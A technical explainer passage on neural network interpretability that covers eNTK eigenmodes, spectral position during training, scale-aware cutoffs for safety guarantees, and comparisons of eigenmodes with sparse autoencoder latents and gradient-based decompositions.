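Here wₖ = (vₖ · g)²/‖g‖² is the share of the current loss gradient that lies along mode k, and pₖ = λₖ/tr K is the mode's normalised eigenvalue. The shares add up to 1, so χ is the average of the normalised eigenvalues weighted by these shares. χ is higher when more of the remaining error lies along strong modes.

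The kernel with eigenvalues 9 and 1 has normalised eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the error starts at 1 along each mode and training uses squared error with a learning rate of 0.05. Each step then multiplies the error by 0.55 along the strong mode and by 0.95 along the weak mode.

| Steps | Error along strong mode | Error along weak mode | Share of g on strong mode | Spectral position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
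| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 25% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.4% | 0.10 |

The spectral position falls even though the kernel never changes. After five steps, the spectral position is nearly 0.1, the weak mode's normalised eigenvalue, because almost all the remaining error is in that mode.

The calculation does not require K. The numerator is the squared length of the ordinary parameter gradient, which training computes anyway, and ‖g‖² can be computed from the outputs. Only the trace is difficult, because it sums the squared gradient lengths of all the outputs, and a single training batch in the SimpleStories experiment has about 67 million.

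Nikolaou and colleagues estimate the trace with random vectors z whose entries are 1 or −1 with equal probability. On average, zᵀKz equals the trace. For example, if a 2 × 2 kernel has a and b on the diagonal and c elsewhere, zᵀKz is either a + b + 2c or a + b − 2c, which average to a + b. Since zᵀKz = ‖Jᵀz‖², each random vector requires only one more backward pass. With ten vectors, the estimate varies by about 23% at a single training step, but by about 3% when averaged over 50 steps. The researchers estimate that the measurements added 27% to the computation for the language models and 39% for the image models.

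### The Llama experiments

Nikolaou and colleagues trained small models with the architecture of Meta's language model Llama 2. Eight models with 1.2 to 134 million parameters learned to predict the next token in SimpleStories, a collection of 2 million short synthetic stories. Seven models with 102,600 to 12.5 million parameters learned to predict the next pixel in greyscale versions of CIFAR-5M, a set of generated images that resemble CIFAR-10. They trained each model for one pass through its data and repeated every run with three random initialisations.

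In both settings, the spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. Larger models reached lower values, while the curves of smaller models flattened as training continued. Nikolaou and colleagues call this capacity to learn from weak modes "spectral reach" and suggest that it helps explain why larger models achieve lower losses.

The ordering by size also appeared in image classifiers. Nikolaou and colleagues repeated the test on these classifiers with a parameterisation that keeps the intensity of feature learning constant across widths. Larger models still reached lower values, so differences in that intensity do not explain the ordering.

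χ can also fall because the trace grows, even if learning doesn't move to weaker modes. If the strong eigenvalue in the example grew from 9 to 99 after the network had learned that mode, χ would drop from 0.1 to 0.01, although the error would still lie along the same weak mode. To check for this, Nikolaou and colleagues multiplied χ by the trace, which gives the unnormalised average eigenvalue. The trace grew roughly tenfold, but χ fell by a larger factor, so the product still fell.

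Noise is harder to rule out. The researchers replaced ‖Jᵀg‖² with the inner product of the parameter gradients on two different batches, one from training and one from a validation set. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. It has nothing left to learn, but g is not zero because only one of the two words actually comes next. These errors point in random directions, so the inner product between batches averages zero, and so does χ. A low χ can therefore mean that a model is learning from weak modes or that most of its remaining error is unpredictable. Larger models come closer to the true probabilities, so noise may contribute to their lower values.

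Decomposing the kernel directly avoids some of this ambiguity. This is feasible for the model with 3.8 million parameters when the kernel is reduced to one story and 40 vocabulary entries. After training, the loss gradient had shifted moderately towards modes with smaller eigenvalues, as the falling χ implies. The researchers expect a larger shift in the full kernel. Because the test covers only one story and one model, it can confirm the direction of the change but not its size or the ordering across models.

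### Frozen and learned representations

Nikolaou and colleagues tested whether feature learning matters for spectral reach by training only the last layer and freezing the rest. The frozen layers were either random or taken from a fully trained model. The spectral position ended lower with layers from the trained model than with random ones, for every model size and on both datasets.

The eigenmodes of a last linear layer are the PCA scores of its inputs, so the comparison suggests that trained activations contain weak directions that remain useful for prediction after the model has learned the strong ones. An analyst who kept only the leading principal components would also miss these directions, so the problem is not specific to the eNTK.

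The size of the difference is uncertain. The last layers overfitted late in training, which also lowers χ, so the researchers kept only the highest 10% of the values in each measurement window. They applied the same filter to all models and argue that this avoids bias. But this filter raises a noisy series more than a steady one, so it could still distort the ratios if one kind of model is noisier than the other.

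The trace of the kernel rose when all layers were trained but stayed constant when the backbone was random and frozen. Larger gradients partly compensate for small normalised eigenvalues, so feature learning may let a network keep learning from modes that would otherwise be too slow.

### What this means for the leading modes

Spectral position shows where the remaining error lies at one moment of training, not which modes produce the output. In the two-mode example, the strong mode has almost no share of the loss gradient after five steps because the network has already learned it, but it still supplies more than half of the squared output. The leading modes can therefore contain much of what the network has learned even when χ is low.

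The kernel also changes during training, so a feature learned through a weak mode may not stay weak. In the two-layer addition network, functions of a + b started among hundreds of modes at the bottom of the spectrum and ended in the second block from the top. If language models behave the same way, some of what they learn through weak modes will be among the leading modes of the final kernel.

Nikolaou and colleagues also do not examine what individual modes respond to. They ask whether strong modes correspond to simple structure and weak ones to more abstract structure, but leave the question open. Their results do not conflict with Lin's finding that some leading modes in Gemma track grammar.

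It is risky to assume that nothing important lies below a cutoff, because large models still improve late in training, and the improvement seems to come largely from modes with small eigenvalues. Unless those modes all rise into the top 25, a list of the top 25 will omit some of the finer knowledge that distinguishes a good model from a mediocre one. One could measure how much is lost by projecting the network's outputs onto the leading k modes and recording what share of their squared length remains for each k. Doing this separately for common and rare tokens would show which knowledge is lost first as k shrinks.

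### The cutoff as a choice of resolution

One can treat the cutoff as a choice of resolution, rather than treating the leading modes as a complete list of features. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, including Lin, 2026) proposes this as part of a research agenda. The idea comes from renormalisation, a set of methods in physics for describing a system at a chosen scale. A physicist averages out the fine detail, adjusts the description to compensate, and checks that it still predicts the large-scale quantities of interest.

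Raising the eNTK cutoff gives a coarser approximation to the network. Whether a mode matters depends on the behaviour the analyst wants to predict and how much error is acceptable. For example, a mode that is irrelevant to predicting whether the next word is a noun might be essential for predicting which noun it is.

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish between cutoffs that an analyst imposes, such as keeping the top 25 modes, and cutoffs that training produces, which may appear as cliffs in the spectrum. They want the analyst's cutoffs to follow the ones training produces. This is possible for the addition networks, which have clear cliffs, but a steep spectrum without cliffs would have no natural cutoff.

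To be useful for safety, the approach would have to show that changes confined to the discarded modes cannot alter a chosen behaviour by more than a known amount, which Greenspan and colleagues call separation of scales. Eigenvalues provide one such bound. To first order, a parameter change of length ε along a mode with eigenvalue λ changes the outputs by ε√λ, so if every discarded eigenvalue is at most 0.01, a parameter change of length 1 within the discarded directions changes the outputs by at most 0.1.

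This bound applies to small changes to the weights and doesn't limit what the network has already learned. In a linearised model, fitting an output pattern of length 1 along a mode with eigenvalue 0.01 requires moving the parameters a distance of 10. Training can move them that far over many steps, and deleting the mode would then remove the whole pattern. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use the same relation to measure how hard a target is for a kernel to learn, dividing each squared component of the target by the eigenvalue of the corresponding mode.

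A low average error would not give the guarantee either. Suppose a network produces a dangerous output of size 1 on one input in 10,000, and a truncated kernel gives zero on that input but reproduces every other output exactly. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001, but it misses the dangerous output entirely. In the linear theory of Lim and colleagues, rare patterns tend to have small eigenvalues, so a cutoff would probably remove this kind of behaviour first. Greenspan and colleagues list a related failure, in which a component that looks negligible at coarse resolution still has a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour.

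They propose starting with synthetic data that have a known hierarchy of features. For example, a network could learn to classify objects into broad categories that divide into narrower ones. If eigenvalues are a good measure of resolution, lowering the cutoff should reveal the broad categories before the narrower ones. They could then disturb only the discarded modes and check that the network's broad classifications stay the same on every input, including rare ones.

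## Eigenmodes and sparse autoencoder features compared

Researchers who look for unlabelled features in language models mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so an SAE would be the most informative baseline for eNTK eigenmodes. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct comparison.

Lin's Gemma test set probably contains too little text to train an SAE, but researchers could train one on other text and score it on the same windows. A public SAE would also work if one exists for this model, perhaps in Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection for the Gemma 3 models. Until someone runs the test, the comparison has to rely on the mathematics of the two methods and on separate experiments.

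### How an SAE is trained

An SAE takes the activation vector h from one place in a network, such as the residual stream at one token after one layer. It computes

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Each entry of z is a latent. The researcher chooses how many latents there are, usually many more than h has dimensions. Column dᵢ of D is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

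‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, so only a few latents are active on any token. The columns of D have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging D. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

A sparse autoencoder latent assigns each input a number, zᵢ, so it is a candidate feature in the same sense as an eigenmode. Unlike most eigenmodes, it also has one fixed direction in activation space.

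An ordinary SAE's loss does not involve the network's output, so the SAE can use latents for activity that the network hardly uses. Shi and colleagues describe a case study by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, although disturbing that direction after the first token barely changed the output. An SAE trained to preserve the network's output and its later activations used two. The eNTK takes the output into account because it consists of output gradients.

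### Superposition and modular addition

In the smallest toy model of superposition, the hidden layer contains only h = x₁ − x₂. An SAE with the two latents ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recovers both features exactly whenever only one is active. The eNTK also separates them, but its gradients contain the raw inputs and the labelled outputs, whereas the SAE requires only h.

The pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, is harder. For a latent to return the exact strength of its feature, its encoder row must have an inner product of 1 with the feature's direction, and its bias must be zero. Every such row also has a positive inner product with at least one neighbouring direction, so that neighbouring feature activates the latent too. A negative bias removes these false activations but also stops the latent from activating when its own feature is weak. TopK with k = 1 avoids the problem on inputs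 with a single feature, because the correct latent always has the largest value.

The design of the SAE also matters in larger tests. Shi and colleagues summarise a 2026 benchmark by Korznikov and colleagues, who generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, two popular designs explained about 67% of the variance but matched only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, recovery ranged from 7% to 43% across designs. An accurate reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the right features, but SAEs can do better than PCA in heavy superposition, since PCA could have returned at most 100 directions here.

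Modular addition raises a different problem. Suppose a network uses one frequency, so its activations for the 29 possible sums lie on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, for the positive and negative halves of the cosine and the sine, reconstruct the circle exactly, with an average penalty of about 1.27α. An SAE with 29 latents can instead give each sum its own latent, with the encoder

zⱼ = ReLU(43 (dⱼ · h − 0.977))

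This latent is about 1 for sum j and zero for all other sums. The reconstruction is again exact, but the penalty is only α, the lowest possible value for points at distance 1 from the origin.

The SAE loss is therefore lower for detectors such as "the sum is 7" than for the waves that researchers regard as the ground-truth features. The cosine between such a detector and a wave is at most √(2/29) ≈ 0.26, so an SAE could represent the circle perfectly and still fail Lin's alignment test. Together, the latents encode the circle, and their directions all lie in its plane.

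Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* makes the same point about curved shapes in general, that a group of SAE features can cover a whole shape but no single feature can. For a network that uses waves, the leading eigenspace is a more compact description than a group of SAE features.

Networks trained on chess games are a test case between toy models and ordinary language models, because the state of the board is known. According to Shi and colleagues, the best SAEs scored 0.48 when single latents were used to classify properties of the board, whereas linear classifiers trained on the same activations scored 0.98. SAEs trained on a random network scored 0.11. The SAEs therefore found some of what the network had learned about the board, but missed much of it.

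### Why "noun" and "singular" cannot both be eigenvectors

Let v₁ and v₂ be eigenvectors of a per-class kernel K with eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂. Because K is symmetric,

λ₁⟨v₁, v₂⟩ = ⟨Kv₁, v₂⟩ = ⟨v₁, Kv₂⟩ = λ₂⟨v₁, v₂⟩

Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues have an inner product of zero, so two properties that are correlated over the dataset cannot both be exact eigenvectors with different eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are equal, both can be eigenvectors, but then so is every mixture of them.

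Suppose that, of ten text windows, five continue with a noun and five with a singular word, and that four of these words are both, as in "dog". Let g and s be the vectors for "noun" and "singular", with the mean subtracted and scaled to length 1. Their cosine is 0.6. If the kernel responds equally to both properties, so that K = ggᵀ + ssᵀ, its eigenvectors are g + s, with eigenvalue 1.6, and g − s, with eigenvalue 0.4.

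| Next word | Windows | Noun | Singular | Leading mode | Weaker mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular noun ("dog") | 4 | yes | yes | 0.35 | 0 |
| Plural noun ("dogs") | 1 | yes | no | 0 | 0.71 |
| Singular, not a noun ("he") | 1 | no | yes | 0 | −0.71 |
| Neither ("quickly") | 4 | no | no | −0.35 | 0 |

The kernel was built from exactly these two properties, but neither mode matches either one. The leading mode has a cosine of 0.89 with each property. Its AUROC is 0.98 for each, since the only pair it fails to rank is the plural noun and the singular word that is not a noun. A mode can therefore have a high AUROC for "noun" and be just as much about number.

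The limit is less strict for Lin's Gemma modes, which come from the flattened kernel. Each mode is roughly a list of scores multiplied by a direction in the residual stream. The inner product of two such modes is the inner product of their scores times the inner product of their directions, so if the directions are orthogonal, the scores can have any correlation. Modes from different layers don't have to be orthogonal, and Lin's best modes for nouns and singular words came from layers 15 and 16.

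SAE latents can have overlapping directions and correlated scores, so an SAE can represent both properties, but its loss may favour a different set of latents. Suppose "noun" and "singular" each add a unit vector to the activations, and the two vectors are at right angles. With one latent for each property, the penalty on a singular noun is 2α. A single latent for "singular noun", with its direction halfway between the two, reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of 1.41α. Over the ten windows, replacing the two latents with one for singular nouns, one for other nouns and one for other singular words lowers the average penalty from α to 0.77α.

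Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate this effect with coloured shapes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A small SAE might learn three colours and three shapes, while a larger one might learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square", so that it needs only one active latent per input.

Both methods can merge correlated properties, eigenmodes because the eigenvectors are orthogonal and sparse autoencoders because their loss rewards sparsity. Neither can separate properties that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no objective based only on reconstruction can reliably do so without further assumptions.

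*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) trained SAEs with penalties of different strengths on the overlap between their directions in activation space. A language model then had to match each latent's description to one of five text snippets. It succeeded 37% to 47% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and the strength of the penalty made no significant difference. So making directions more orthogonal need not make latents harder to interpret. The result does not bear directly on eigenmodes, because their scores over the inputs must be orthogonal, rather than their directions in activation space.

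### Rotations, random seeds and dictionary sizes

An eigendecomposition is unique except where eigenvalues are equal or nearly equal. An SAE's loss has many local minima, and the random initial weights determine which one training reaches. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. For one with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and across nine seeds about 35% of latents appeared in only one run.

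Many of the unshared latents had good descriptions. For example, one run produced a latent for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court case citations, but its nearest counterpart in the other run responded to short character groups inside words. An interpretable latent therefore may not appear in another run.

The figures depend heavily on the setup. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues matched 94% of latents between two SAEs with 3,072 latents each, using a looser criterion that compared only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose found that sharing falls as the dictionary grows, rises with longer training, and is higher for SAEs with the penalty on Σzᵢ than for TopK SAEs. The low figures are a reason for caution about large modern SAEs in particular.

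Changing the dictionary size also changes the latents. Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information. Others made the reconstruction worse unless they replaced the existing latents they overlapped with. Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents from a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE had only 2,304 latents, with about four active at a time, but explained 55% of the variance in those directions. It split a latent for "Einstein", for example, into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that SAEs do not find a unique, complete set of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task.

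In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappeared across seeds. The average was about 75%, but most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

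Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable latents are different bases for the same subspace, which would closely resemble a block of eigenmodes with nearly equal eigenvalues. However, the effective dimension of that subspace is about 60% of the whole space, and two random subspaces of that size would already reach 60% of the maximum overlap. Better evidence is that a classifier they trained on one SAE to recognise unstable latents by their directions worked almost as well on SAEs from other seeds.

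As a remedy for this instability, they pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained an SAE starting from them. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Another proposed remedy ties latents to typical data points. According to Shi and colleagues, a later analysis attributed its stability to a starting point shared across runs and found no advantage when the runs started independently.

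The eNTK has no training seed of its own, and its eigenvalues show which of its eigenvectors are ambiguous. SAEs have no equivalent indicator, so researchers have to retrain an SAE to find which of its features are ambiguous. But eigenmodes depend on the dataset, and how much they change from one sample to another is an open question. Lin repeated the analysis with new windows but compared AUROC scores, which don't show whether the same modes reappeared. Matching modes from two samples by their scores on a third would answer this and give a figure comparable to those for SAEs.

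### Numbers, costs and interventions

| | Eigenmodes in Lin's Gemma test | Typical SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 25 per layer | thousands to millions per layer |
| Text needed | 65,536 tokens | about 500 million tokens |
| Score on most inputs | not zero | zero |
| Scoring new text | one gradient calculation per mode | one matrix product for all latents |
| Natural intervention | change the weights | change the activations |

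A per-class kernel over N inputs has at most N eigenmodes, and fewer if the layer is narrow. An SAE's designer chooses how many latents it has. Shi and colleagues mention SAEs with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, although only about 12 million of the Claude latents were ever active. Neither the rank of a kernel nor the size of a dictionary measures how many features a network has.

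Sparse autoencoders use more than 7,000 times as much data as the eNTK, but the eNTK's advantage in computation is smaller. Lin ran 50 Lanczos steps for each of 18 layers, which required forward and backward passes over the equivalent of about 59 million tokens.

Applying a mode to new text also costs more. For a per-class kernel, the score can be written as

F(x) = ∇f(x) · Jᵀψ

where ∇f(x) is the parameter gradient on the new input. The analyst can compute the vector Jᵀψ once, but it has an entry for every parameter in the layer. An SAE is therefore better suited to searching billions of tokens, and the eNTK to studying a situation for which only a few hundred examples exist.

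Sparse scores are easier to interpret because a reader can look at a good share of the cases in which a feature is active. In the SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, a stable latent was active on 0.44% of tokens on average. An eigenmode has a positive or negative score on every window in Lin's dataset, so the 20 highest-scoring windows are only 2% of the cases to examine.

Interpreting eigenmodes or sparse autoencoder features from their top examples is risky. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which people looked for patterns in sets of sentences. The participants found one in 80% of the sets that scored highest on a model's own coordinates, 82% of the sets that scored highest on random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Lin's three readable modes would be more convincing if they were shown alongside the top windows for random combinations of modes.

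These differences complicate the missing Gemma comparison. An SAE with 16,384 latents per layer has far more chances of a good match than 25 eigenmodes, so a fair test would give both methods the same number of candidates. AUROC also penalises sparse latents. A latent that is active on 30% of nouns and nothing else never gives a false alarm, but its AUROC is only 0.65, because it scores the remaining nouns zero, the same as every non-noun. The test should therefore include small groups of latents as well as single ones.

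Researchers intervene with an SAE by adding a latent's direction to the activations or setting the latent to a chosen value. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs did worse at steering than prompting and fine-tuning in one large comparison. Researchers have not yet tested steering with eigenmodes. Lin's Gemma modes also have a direction in the final residual stream, so researchers could try adding that direction to the activations without changing the weights.

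### Making gradient features sparse

SAEs decompose activations into sparse features, while the eNTK's eigenmodes decompose gradients into orthogonal ones. L3D, a method introduced by Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, combines sparsity with gradients. For each input, it computes the parameter gradient that would move the output closer to, or further from, the output on another random input. It then learns a set of parameter directions so that a few of them are enough to reconstruct each gradient.

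On the toy model of superposition with five features and two hidden dimensions, L3D found five directions, one for each feature and nearly parallel to the true ones, although the reconstruction error was 19%. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the output for the corresponding feature. The setup favoured L3D, since Chrisman and colleagues set the number of directions to five and the network has a separate output for every feature. In another toy network, features that were always active together shared a single direction, as one would expect.

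They also split one attention layer of a small language model trained on TinyStories into 100 directions. The error rose to 40%, but many directions were easy to interpret. For example, one mainly affected the prediction of "you" after "Thank".

Rosser's *Gradient Atoms*, the source of the steering results for Gemma-3 4B, applies the idea to the documents in a fine-tuning set. The fine-tuning changed only 2.2 million added parameters, which keeps the gradients manageable. Before learning the atoms, Rosser reduces each document's gradient to 6,800 numbers, divides each number by the square root of the estimated curvature in its direction, and scales the resulting vector to length 1. The division keeps directions in which the loss is very sensitive from dominating. An atom's coherence is the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of its top 20 documents.

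These gradients are closely related to the eNTK. By the chain rule, the inner product of the loss gradients for two documents is

∇L(x) · ∇L(x′) = Σᵢⱼ ∂L/∂fᵢ(x) Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) ∂L/∂fⱼ(x′)

where i and j run over the outputs at all tokens. It is the eNTK weighted by the remaining errors. Apart from the curvature correction and the rescaling, the eigenvectors of this matrix are the orthogonal counterpart of Rosser's atoms. The curvature correction makes the eigenvalues more equal, so the eigenvectors become less meaningful and the choice of directions depends more on sparsity.

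With a sparsity penalty of 0.01, the median atom drew on about 2,500 documents, half the dataset, and about 20 atoms had a coherence above 0.1. With a penalty of 0.1, the median fell to about 100 documents, and 43 atoms had a coherence above 0.1. With a penalty of 1, every coefficient was zero.

Even at the best setting, 457 of the 500 atoms had a coherence below 0.1, and Rosser considers most of them noise or overly broad mixtures. That judgment may be too harsh, because the atom for bulleted lists barely passed the threshold and still had the strongest steering effect. The atoms also split the way SAE latents do. Among the 50 most coherent, three were for correcting grammar and five for writing code.

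Sparsity could also be added after the eigendecomposition, by looking for sparse combinations of the leading modes. In the ten-window example, suppose the constant vector is also a mode. Of the combinations of the three modes that have no negative scores, the ones with the most zeros are exactly "noun", "singular", "not a noun" and "not singular". Choosing the sparsest combinations therefore recovers both properties without labels, even though neither was an eigenvector.

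Real modes contain noise, so the zeros would only be approximate. The sparsity rule can select a rotation, but it selects the correct one only if the network's own features are sparse, meaning absent from many inputs. In the two-layer addition network, the rule would turn the first block and the constant into detectors such as "a is 7" instead of waves.
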